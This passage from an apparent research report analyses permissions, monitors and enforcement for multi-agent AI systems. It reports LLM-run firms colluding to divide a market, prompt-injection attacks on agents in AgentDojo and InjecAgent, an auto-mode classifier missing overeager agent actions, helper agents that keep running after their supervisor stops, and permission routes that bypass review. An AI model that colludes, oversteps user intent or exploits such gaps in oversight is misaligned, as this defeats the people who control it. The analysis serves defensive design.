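Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to set permissions without predicting what each task will need. The agent's owner sets a small baseline of permissions and a wider set the agent may request, while the organisation specifies combinations it may never hold. Extra permissions expire, and holding them uses up a budget. More powerful permissions use more of it, with illustrative weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The agent sees these weights while it plans, so it can choose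 an approach that uses less of the budget or give back a permission it no longer needs. The owner then makes a few decisions per agent instead of one per task. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the idea, and they acknowledge that an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget, so software outside the agent has to enforce it.

Another approach is to train agents to use less authority than they have. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on 1,500 tasks. Software scored each action for risks such as changing data, reading secrets or affecting more than the task required. The reward rose when the model completed the task and fell when it used more authority than the task needed. On 500 other tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.36%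 to 98.48%, and the share that succeeded with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%.

About 30 points of that 34-point gain came from completing more tasks, and 4 came from restraint. The figures describe the best of three training runs, which scored 97.63% on a smaller test where the other two scored about 86%. The training still required someone to specify permissions, because each task in the catalogue came with a definition of sufficient authority. Tu and Tu could supply the definitions because they generated the tasks from templates, but a company whose agents take on unfamiliar work would have to find them elsewhere.

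In the report's notation, this training changes b but not R. The agent becomes less likely to use an unnecessary permission, though the software would still let it. Tu and Tu therefore present learned restraint as an addition to permission checks, not a replacement for them.

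## How are the rules enforced, and is it enough to state them?

A rule that relies on an agent's restraint fails when the agent doesn't restrain itself. Designers can give the same rule three strengths. At the invoice company, the weakest version is a sentence in the payer's prompt, "Never pay an unverified invoice." A stronger version adds a program that looks for such payments and penalizes the payer, for example by suspending it. In the strongest version, the payment software blocks any payment of an unverified invoice, so the payer can't break the rule. *Institutional AI* explains that researchers who study norms in multi-agent systems call hard limits of this kind "regimentation" and call monitoring with sanctions "enforcement."

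Only regimentation makes an outcome impossible for agents to reach. Written rules and sanctions work by influencing the agent's choices, so experiments are needed to find out how well they work.

### Firms that divide a market

*Institutional AI* compared a written rule with sanctions in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, make the same two products. Every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and a product's price falls as the firms' combined output of it rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. One firm has lower costs for product A, and the other for product B. The firms can't exchange messages, but they see past prices, quantities, market shares and profits, and they keep notes from round to round. They are instructed to maximise long-run profit.

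The experiment replicates one by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which two firms could earn more by not competing. If the firms together make Q units of a product, it sells for 100 − Q/2 dollars. Each product costs one firm $40 per unit and the other $50, and each firm has the lower cost for one product. If each firm chooses its most profitable quantities given what the other makes, it produces about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product, it can produce 60 units, sell them for $70 each and earn (70 − 40) × 60 = $1,800, while customers pay more and get fewer units.

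The outcome measure is a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on how much each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with the competitive quantities. A complete division of the market is tier 4, which counts as severe.

The firms played under three regimes. The first had no rule against collusion. In the second, the prompt included a written notice that prohibited coordination, market division and output restriction, and warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored. In the third, software detected signs of collusion and punished the firms for them. Three configurations used one model for both firms, and three paired different models. Each of the six configurations was run 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

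| | No rule | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average tier, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
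| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Sanctions lowered the average tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition had a small average effect and gave no reliable improvement, but Grok-4 Fast colluded less when it read the prohibition and GPT-5 Mini colluded more. With 15 runs each, some of this may be chance.

The experiment was also a hard test for a written rule, because obeying it cost the agents money and the rest of the prompt included instructions to make as much as possible. Even the notice included an instruction for each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit. A written rule that didn't conflict with the agent's goal might be more effective.

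### Who detects and who punishes

The sanctions follow a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warning, then fined, then suspended. It can return to active when a penalty expires or its behaviour improves. The agents can't change the file.

Two programs apply the graph. The Oracle, which contains no language model, detects possible collusion by using fixed thresholds to look for four patterns: firms changing output together, outputs that stay too similar, one firm dominating a product, and firms specialising. The Controller punishes firms, but it can move them only along paths listed in the graph, and it logs every move. A mistaken detection can therefore still lead to a fine, but not to an unannounced punishment.

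A fine takes 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and the rate rises with repeat violations. Suspension stops the firm's production for several rounds. After two clean rounds, a firm can earn a credit that reduces its fine.

According to *Institutional AI*, sanctions deter collusion if

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. With Lin and colleagues' figures, dividing the market brings each firm an extra $356 per round. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 costs $630, so it deters a profit-maximising firm if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough.

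The threat alone didn't make the firms follow the rules. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also rejected 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

### Did the fines do the work?

The sanctions came with more information than the written prohibition. In every round, each firm received a notice with its own status and the other firm's. A fined firm also learned its penalty rate and how much it had paid. The notices advised firms under review or penalty to diversify across products and told them how many more clean rounds they needed for relief. Firms under the written prohibition read the same text every time.

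The two regimes therefore differed in money, feedback and advice. An agent that followed the advice to make both products would lower its tier even if it didn't care about fines. Some overlap is unavoidable because a fine can't influence an agent that never learns of it, but a group that received the same notices without losing money would show how much the fines added. The designers had also picked the sanction settings after trying several candidates in this market, while the prohibition was a single fixed text. The results support the whole package of notices and fines, a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that enforceable consequences made the difference.

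The outcome measure has a weakness too, since it gives good scores to much the same behaviour as the notices recommend. With the figures above, if each firm made 30 units of both products, the price would stay at $70 and each firm would earn $1,500, still more than by competing. Yet the collusion tier would be 0, because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The Oracle might react to such similar outputs, but the tier wouldn't reveal the problem. The fall in tiers therefore shows that the firms divided the market less, but doesn't prove that customers paid lower prices. Total profit fell by 16% compared with no rule, partly because of the fines.

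This collusion is hard to prevent with software because it is a pattern across two firms and many rounds, and each decision in it may look innocent. Software could force each firm to make some of both products, but this would also block honest specialisation, and the firms could still restrict output. A payment to an unregistered account is much easier to prevent, because a program can recognise it from a single call before the money moves.

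### A tool call, step by step

A reference monitor is a program outside the model that checks every tool call against the access policy before it runs. Muruaga and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have each built one for AI agents. In a design that combines features of both, a call from the invoice company's payer to pay a €12,400 bill would go through six steps.

1. Proposal. The payer's model writes a call to the payment function with the invoice, account and amount. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, AgentCap, it must also choose a purpose from a fixed list, such as "pay bill". The monitor treats all of this as a request.
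2. Identity. The monitor establishes which agent sent the call, in which session and on whose behalf. It takes this from signed records, because a deceived model could claim to be anyone.
3. Policy check. The monitor checks the action, the resource and the arguments, along with any limit on the number of calls. It may also consider earlier actions in the session, since permitted steps can combine badly. If any check fails or any information is missing, it refuses the call.
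4. Approval. The amount is above €10,000, so the monitor requires the finance officer's consent. The approval works once and only for this exact call.
5. Log. The monitor records the request, the decision and the reason. Muruaga's monitor does this before the call runs, and refuses the call if it can't reach the log.
6. Execution. The monitor forwards the call to the payment service and returns the result to the payer. After a refusal, the payer receives the reason and can try something else.

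Instead of a fixed amount, Muruaga uses a score to decide which calls need approval:

impact = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × possible damage + w₃ × data sensitivity

Each factor ranges from 0 to 1, and the company chooses the weights and the threshold. With equal weights, a payment that scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 has an impact of 0.6, so it would need approval if the threshold were 0.5.

Each log entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone edits or removes an entry in the middle, the codes no longer match. Removing the most recent entries leaves a shorter log that still looks valid, so the company also needs to store the latest code somewhere else.

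The six steps protect only calls that pass through the monitor, so the payer must have no other route to the bank. The monitor also has to count calls as it admits them. Otherwise, two helpers could both spend the last €100 of a shared budget by asking at the same moment.

AgentCap combines hard limits with a form of sanction. Each agent has a trust score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8. Each refused call or unusual result multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. The agent loses permission to write after the second and all its permissions after the third.

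An honest mistake can have severe consequences for an agent because its trust score recovers slowly. A normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so an agent that has fallen to 0.56 needs 79 normal results to get back to 0.8, the minimum for sending money in the sample banking policy. One wrongful refusal could stop an honest agent from making payments for some time.

### Labels that agents can't change

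The policy check in step 3 has to account for where information came from. For example, the invoice company's checker is allowed to write to the supplier register, so a monitor that checked only permissions would not stop it from copying in a forged account number.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, address this with mandatory labels, which an administrator sets and the agents can't change. Their system, SEAgent, labels every tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is personal. It also labels agents and databases. A language model can suggest the labels, but a person has to check them.

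While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves. Each message between agents, tool call and tool result adds an arrow. Before a call runs, SEAgent checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive write if a path leads to it from untrusted outside information, however many agents the path passes through.

If the inbox had the label "untrusted" and editing the register counted as a sensitive write, this rule would refuse the forged change:

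inbox → reader → checker → edit register

A rule that refuses any payment whose path begins in the inbox would stop a forgery even if neither the reader nor the checker noticed it. But it would also refuse every honest payment, because every invoice arrives in the inbox. The labels record where information came from, and the graph cannot show that the checker later confirmed an account number by telephone.

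Under its rules, SEAgent can ask a person for approval instead of refusing, and the person can choose to always allow the same path. That exception would let legitimate invoices through, but a forged invoice could follow the same path, so the company would still need to check the account number.

Ji and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem. In one test, SEAgent wrongly refused two tasks in which an agent consulted Wikipedia and then recorded health data or booked an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would end the false alarms but also remove the protection against harmful content in its articles.

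If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas the payment policy described earlier would refuse it.

Labels also have to carry over from one task to the next. SEAgent clears both its graph and the agents' working context after each round, then uses a language model to retrieve earlier information relevant to the next request. Every retrieved item keeps a record of its source, so SEAgent can restore the item's arrows in the graph.

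### What the monitors prevented and what they cost

All three systems have results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks in which some of the material an agent reads contains harmful instructions. The table shows how often the harmful action succeeded and how turning on the monitor changed the share of users' tasks completed.

| System | Model | Harm without monitor | Harm with monitor | Users' tasks completed |
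|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent (Ji and colleagues) | – | 39.1% | 0% | – |
| Muruaga: sending data or money out | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75–100% | 0% | See below |
| Muruaga: destroying data or accounts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 4.0% | See below |
| Muruaga: altering records or bookings | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.5% | 12.1% | See below |
| AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao) | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | +1.3 points |
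| AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao) | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −0.6 points |

In a separate measurement with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Muruaga found that the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the monitor refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. AgentCap barely reduced completion on tasks that contained harmful instructions, perhaps because stopping a harmful action also kept the agent on its original task. On tasks without such instructions, it reduced completion by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4.

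The table can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests differ. Muruaga inserted the harmful call directly to test how the monitor would respond if the model were fully compromised. The other two studies let the model read the material and decide what to do, so in some of their tests the model's own decision prevented the harm.

On InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 similar cases, Ji and colleagues report no successful harm with SEAgent. When Muruaga inserted the harmful calls and simulated a simplified SEAgent that tracked sensitive data without the full graph, 29.5% succeeded. With his own monitor, 29.2% did. It blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the cases where a single permitted action did the damage. His monitor checks types of action and leaves the details of each call to other software, so it can't distinguish paying a supplier from paying a thief.

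AgentCap checks where important details came from. On InjecAgent, it reduced the rate of successful harm from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to 0% with GPT-5.4. In some of the remaining GPT-4o cases, the policy did not mark a detail as important or a source as untrusted. Others involved a harmful written answer, which a tool-call monitor does not examine. AgentCap also lowered the completion rate for ordinary InjecAgent tasks by 11.7 percentage points with GPT-4o and 5.9 with GPT-5.4.

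Ji and colleagues measured protection and useful work on different sets of tasks, so they have no figure for lost work on the tasks where they recorded zero harm. On 214 tasks involving 52 tools, an unprotected agent got 73.0% of the work right, compared with 68.3% for SEAgent with its memory component. The loss was much larger on tasks that needed two tools, where the score dropped from 74.4% to 50.0%. The test doesn't separate the effect of refused calls from that of poor memory retrieval.

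Permission checks add little delay. On an otherwise idle laptop, Muruaga's full check typically took 0.05 milliseconds, and 99% of checks finished within 0.24 milliseconds. Each of AgentCap's checks typically took under 0.2 milliseconds, and SEAgent's policy checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. These figures exclude network delays and the model's response time. SEAgent's memory was slower because it makes extra calls to a language model, which raised the time for a simple task from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds.

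How the policies are written may matter more than which monitor applies them. Muruaga compared a new system with Progent, a monitor by Shi and colleagues, using handwritten policies for Progent. Progent completed about as many tasks as Muruaga's system and also stopped all the harmful actions in the domains compared. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's comparison, GPT-4o generated Progent's policies during each task. Progent completed only 59.6% of tasks that contained harmful instructions, compared with 74.9% for their system, AgentCap, which used handwritten policies. The two comparisons used different models and task sets, but the generated policies plausibly lowered Progent's completion rate because they were too narrow, often allowing only the values that the model had expected. A company that writes policies by hand avoids some of the refusals that narrow policies cause, but takes on the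 work described in the previous section.

The evidence for systems with several agents is more limited. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for harm that passes between agents, so they showed SEAgent's protection with a worked example. They also tested teams of five and nine agents, but without labels or policies, so the results don't measure how much useful work the rules would block. Muruaga's monitor gave the expected answer in 99 delegation scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and AgentCap refused all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Each monitor's developers also designed its test scenarios.

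### Reviewers make mistakes too

Muruaga's simulated approver restored some of the lost work, but the test didn't measure how often a real approver would approve something harmful. The best figures on this come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. The 93% approval rate for permission prompts mentioned earlier comes from its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 97%.

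Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

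Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in its "auto mode", a language model that decides whether each action may proceed. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have blocked 943. People might take more care with their own projects than in a test environment set up for a study. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published these figures when it made auto mode the default for many users.

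The classifier does worse on less obvious cases. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which its agent went beyond what the user wanted, usually while trying to help. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Tu and Tu cite an outside test in which the classifier missed as many as 81% of dangerous actions. In the same test, 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a classifier check, and an edit can sometimes make the same change as a command that the classifier would have checked.

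In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

Anthropic could make the classifier stricter, but it would then block more harmless work. A quick first check missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary calls. A second check, which reasons about each flagged call, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At those rates, if 10 calls in 10,000 were harmful, the classifier would block about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones. A trust score that fell after every block would then mostly penalise agents that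 had done nothing wrong.

Auto mode handles a refusal more gently, giving the agent the reason and telling it to look for a safer approach, not a way around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decision to the user, or stops the agent if no user is available.

Delegation makes the reviewer's job harder, because a helper receives its task from the orchestrator and the instruction looks like a request from the user. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task when the orchestrator hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's request. When the helper finishes, the classifier checks its actions again in case something the helper read misled it. By then, any harmful action the classifier missed has already happened, and it can only attach a warning to the results.

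Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems, but people may review better when they make fewer, broader decisions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with. Even so, the invoice company would probably get better review from its finance officer by asking about a few unusual bills a day than about every payment.

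## How much authority does a permission setting really grant?

The finance officer's review protects the invoice company only if nobody can make a large payment without it. The setting that requires the review doesn't guarantee this, because it covers one route to a payment and the agents may have others. AuthorityLens, which Chen and colleagues introduced in September 2026, is a method for comparing all the routes. An evaluator starts with an outcome, such as money reaching a supplier's account, and works out which groups of principals could cause it by any route the system permits.

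### The smallest group that can act

The evaluator first lists the outcomes that matter, a list Chen and colleagues call a portfolio. The evaluator then tests one configuration, the settings and authorisation rules that stay the same throughout the test. Agents may start and stop under that configuration, so the evaluator has to consider every situation that can arise under it.

A group of principals is sufficient for an outcome if the rules let its members bring it about without anyone else's help. A sufficient group is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any member would make it insufficient. If the payer could pay small bills alone, {payer} would be a minimal sufficient coalition for paying them. {payer, finance officer} would also be sufficient, but not minimal, because the payer doesn't need the officer.

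Three measures follow from these coalitions:

System Authority: v = r / n

Authority Separation: m̄ = (sum of m(x) over the r possible outcomes) / r

Principal Authority: a(p) = (sum of 1/d(p, x) over all n outcomes) / n

The portfolio has n outcomes, and r of them have at least one sufficient coalition. System Authority is the share of the portfolio that the system can achieve, r/n. The size of the smallest sufficient coalition for outcome x is m(x), and Authority Separation is the average number of principals who must act together. For each principal p, d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for x that includes p. If no minimal coalition includes p, the outcome adds zero to p's score.

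The three banks from the start of the report show how the measures work. The portfolio's one outcome is that the client's compensation arrives.

| Bank | Minimal sufficient coalition | System Authority | Authority Separation | Case handler's authority | Reviewer's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case handler can't pay | None | 0 | Undefined | 0 | – |
| Case handler pays alone | {case handler} | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
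| Case handler requests, reviewer approves | {case handler, reviewer} | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Giving the case handler a payment function raises System Authority, while adding the reviewer raises only Authority Separation.

If the third bank lets the case handler pay alone while the reviewer is on leave, Authority Separation falls back to 1 and the case handler's score rises to 1, because the measures use the smallest coalition in any situation the configuration permits. The reviewer still scores 1/2 because its approval is necessary on other days. The scores can total 1.5 because Principal Authority measures what each principal can do and doesn't divide a fixed total.

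Older measures of voting power divide a fixed total. If a branch manager can pay alone, or a case handler and reviewer can pay together, the best-known of these measures, the Shapley value, gives the manager 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. Chen and colleagues give the manager 1 and the others 1/2 each. They argue that the manager can pay without help no matter how many other people can also pay.

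### One Codex setting in numbers

Chen and colleagues applied the method to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Their portfolio, Agent-599, has 599 outcomes, from reading a private file to deploying software or changing business records. Each outcome has an exact test of completion. For example, a credential counts as replaced only if the new one works and the old one no longer does. A principal counts towards a coalition if it carries out part of the operation or has to give fresh approval, but not if it only set up a login beforehand.

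The researchers read the source code, ran controlled tests and supplied the approvals themselves, so the results reflect the rules rather than the agents' choices. System Authority is therefore closely related to the reachable set defined earlier. It is the share of a chosen list that falls within that set.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, two layers control Codex. A sandbox limits the files and network connections that commands can reach, and an approval policy determines when Codex must ask first. By default, the agent can edit files in its working folder but needs approval to edit elsewhere or use the network.

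In Ask mode, where the user gives these approvals, the assistant can bring about 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and 279 together with the user. Two are impossible. So:

Authority Separation = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467

Assistant's authority = (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

User's authority = (279/2) / 599 = 0.233

The denominators differ because an impossible outcome has no coalition size to average, but it still counts against the assistant's score. The user's low score covers only what the user contributes to these operations, not the power to switch Codex to another mode.

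### Thirteen settings compared

The table shows results for all 13 configurations, and those with identical results share a row. The middle columns count outcomes by how many principals each outcome requires. "Review" means that Gemini CLI's optional language-model reviewer is on.

| Configuration | One | Two | Three | Impossible | Authority Separation | Main assistant's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
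| Codex Ask, Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 | 0.764 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build, OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.86 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Default, review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.84 | 0.338 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.69 | 0.603 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.67 | 0.364 |
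| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.01 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Yolo, review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.99 | 0.468 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.09 | 0.121 |
| Gemini Plan, review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.95 | 0.071 |

Full Access mainly changes what Codex can do without the user. In Ask mode, 597 outcomes are possible, 279 of which require the user. Full Access lets Codex bring about all 279 alone. It adds only two new outcomes, so a manager who compared only what is possible in each mode would see almost no difference.

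In Auto mode, a reviewing model takes the user's place. OpenAI notes that this reviewer sees only actions that already need approval, which is consistent with the assistant's unchanged figures. But the reviewer is also an agent with its own tools. Chen and colleagues found that it could bring about 134 outcomes alone, so its score is (134 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.457, almost twice the user's in Ask mode. Most of the 134 only involve reading. Others change something despite the reviewer's read-only setting, because that setting protects only files and the portfolio covers more than files.

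Gemini's reviewer has a clearer effect. Turning it on adds one required participant to every outcome except 11 that finish before the review, but makes no outcome impossible in any mode. In Yolo mode, where the user confirms almost nothing, turning it on lowers the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468.

The planning modes show how little a setting's name reveals about the authority it grants. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes Google's version as read-only, with a subset of the usual tools. It removes the shell, which runs general commands, and the number of possible outcomes drops from 552 to 76. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts ordinary file editing, but shell commands are "not generally denied", according to OpenCode's documentation. Chen and colleagues found that Plan permits the same 537 outcomes as Build, OpenCode's normal working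 mode, and that each outcome needs only one principal.

Gemini's Plan mode also shows why Authority Separation is misleading by itself. Plan mode averages 1.09, compared with 1.86 in Default mode, because it removes most of the outcomes that required the user and keeps the ones that didn't. The lower average therefore doesn't mean that Plan mode is less strict.

### Routes that remain open

As OpenCode's Plan mode shows, a restriction on one interface does little if another permitted interface leads to the same result. Suppose the invoice company requires the finance officer's consent whenever the checker edits an account number in the supplier register's web form. If the checker may also upload a spreadsheet of supplier details without consent, then {checker} remains a minimal sufficient coalition for changing the number, and the new rule adds work but no protection.

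A designer can make an outcome impossible only by closing every route to it. To make the outcome require two principals, the designer has to find every route that one principal can complete alone, and either close it or make it require a second principal. Lowering a single agent's authority only requires changing that agent's easiest routes, but the outcome may remain just as easy for another agent.

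General command tools make it hard to tell how much authority a permission setting grants, because in all three products such a tool can reach hundreds of the 599 outcomes. *Ring-0 by Default* reports a related weakness in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, where access checks are built into individual tools and don't cover the whole process.

Chen and colleagues distinguish request checks, which determine whether a command may run, from resource boundaries, such as sandboxes, which limit what any running command can affect. In their tests, some request checks in Codex and OpenCode missed actions that should have required review. Review remained necessary only where a resource boundary still applied. The team reported the findings privately to OpenAI and OpenCode, but neither had confirmed them when the paper appeared.

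For the invoice company, a request check would inspect the form and the upload separately. A resource boundary at the register would block any new account number the officer hadn't approved, however it was submitted. The resource boundary is safer because the company doesn't have to anticipate every way of submitting a change.

### When more agents means more holders

A company may add agents so that they check one another, but this works only if the new agent's approval is required. If a bank adds a second case handler who can also pay alone, the coalitions become {first handler} and {second handler}. Each handler scores 1, and Authority Separation stays at 1. If the bank instead adds a reviewer who must approve each payment, the only coalition is {handler, reviewer}, and each agent scores 1/2. Chen and colleagues call the first case authority replication and the second authority separation.

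Coding agents duplicate their authority when they start helpers, or sub-agents, to work in parallel. In Codex, a helper has the same score as the main assistant, 0.764 in Ask mode and 1.000 in Full Access. The scores match because, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a helper inherits the current sandbox policy and any sandbox or approval choice the user has made during the session, even if the helper's own file sets a different default. By default, Codex allows up to six agent threads open at once, and in Full Access each could bring about all 599 outcomes alone.

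A helper's job description is a poor guide to its authority. OpenCode's *Agents*, a page of documentation, presents the Explore helper as one that searches and reads without editing files. Yet in the version Chen and colleagues examined in August 2026, Explore scored 0.896, the same as the main agent in Build mode. Gemini CLI does more to limit some of its helpers:

| Gemini helper, Default mode without review | Authority |
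|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.527, the same as the main assistant |
| Investigator | 0.115, from reading only |
| CLI Help | 0 |

A helper can have a permission its parent lacks. Chen and colleagues found this in OpenCode, and OpenCode states that a helper uses its own configured permissions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports instead that OpenCode's helpers inherit the parent's denials. The accounts may describe different versions or different kinds of denial. Either way, the delegation formula given earlier, under which a helper can never have permissions its parent lacks, holds only if designers build in that rule. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such a rule.

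Giving an agent's permissions to helper agents adds risk even if the helpers can't do anything the first agent couldn't. Suppose a harmful document has a 1% chance per day of misleading any given agent into deleting a customer database, independently of the others. With one agent, the daily risk is 1%. With six agents that can each delete the database alone, it is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. If the deletion required two particular agents, the document would have to mislead both, and the risk would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The differences between these risks would be smaller if the agents ran on the same model and tended to make the same mistakes.

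Shutting down a supervising agent may not remove the copies of its authority that its helpers hold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a supervising agent that stops while its helpers keep running unnoticed, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them.

The system-level measures don't capture this replication. Codex in Ask mode has the same System Authority and Authority Separation with one assistant or six, and the main assistant's score doesn't change either. To find replication, the invoice company would have to list every principal and count how many can produce a given outcome alone. Some replication may be useful, for instance if a second payer keeps suppliers paid when the first one fails, but the measures don't include that benefit.

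### What the scores leave out

Agent-599 gives every outcome the same weight, so changing the text colour of a terminal counts as much as deploying software, and splitting one kind of action into several outcomes gives it more influence on the result. Chen and colleagues describe equal weighting as a convention and allow other weights, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose the invoice company lists nine reports the payer can read alone and one large payment that also requires the finance officer. With equal weights, Authority Separation is (9 × 1 + 2) / 10 = 1.1. If the payment carries half the total weight, the figure is 1.5.

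The scores also don't reflect how often an outcome occurs. In Ask mode, 279 outcomes require the user's approval, but users approve nearly all the requests they see, so the requirement may stop very little.

If Chen and colleagues missed a route to an outcome, more groups can bring it about than they found. Correcting that error could only raise System Authority and lower the number of principals the outcome requires. A principal's score could move either way, because a new route might give one agent more authority and make another's approval unnecessary. The results apply only to the versions tested, and the products change often.

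The most consequential choice may be to count every reviewer as a separate principal, regardless of how careless it is or who controls it. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) also look for minimal sufficient coalitions, but they build them from trust domains, so two approvals from the same domain count as one. A trust domain contains everything that an attacker or administrator could control together, for example because its parts share keys or receive updates from the same source.

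This could change the comparison completely. If the assistant and the reviewing model belonged to the same trust domain, the figures for Authority Separation would become:

| Configuration | Reviewer counted separately | Reviewer and assistant counted as one |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Gemini Yolo, review | 1.99 | 1.01 |
| Gemini Default, review | 2.84 | 1.86 |

Codex Auto would then have the same separation as Full Access, and Gemini's reviewer would add nothing. That assessment would be too harsh if the danger is a misleading document, since the reviewer might notice what the assistant missed, but about right if the danger is a corrupted update that affects both the assistant and the reviewer.

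Chen and colleagues hold the rules fixed, but Wu and colleagues also count the power to change them. They model a protocol from their own security company, in which the ordinary route to a protected action requires five trust domains but a route that involves replacing a certificate requires only three. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it analyses a design rather than testing a deployed system. Still, the power to change rules also matters at the invoice company. If an administrator can raise the €10,000 limit above which a payment requires approval, the administrator and the payer can make a large payment together without the finance officer.

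## How can permitted steps add up to a forbidden outcome?

A company can give every agent sensible permissions and still leave open a route that nobody intended. Suppose an HR agent may read salaries so that it can answer managers' questions about pay, and a mail agent may send email outside the company so that it can write to customers and job applicants. The two agents may message each other because the mail agent often needs to ask whom to contact. But the HR agent can put a salary in a message and the mail agent can copy that message into an email, so together they can disclose the company's salaries to a stranger.

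By the measures in AuthorityLens, this disclosure takes two principals. Requiring two principals can safeguard a payment because one usually reviews what the other wants to do. Here the mail agent reviews nothing, and the message may not even identify the figure as a salary. The disclosure also doesn't require a confused deputy, since the HR agent might include the figure in a routine summary that nobody asked it to write.

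### Drawing the routes

The firm can find such combinations by drawing a graph of where information can go. Each permission or link becomes one or more arrows.

| Permission or link | Arrows |
|---|---|
| An agent may read a file | File → agent |
| An agent may write to a file or send to an address | Agent → file or address |
| One agent may message another | Sender → receiver |
| Two agents share a memory | Writer → memory → reader |
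| One agent delegates to another | Both ways, because the task goes out and the result comes back |

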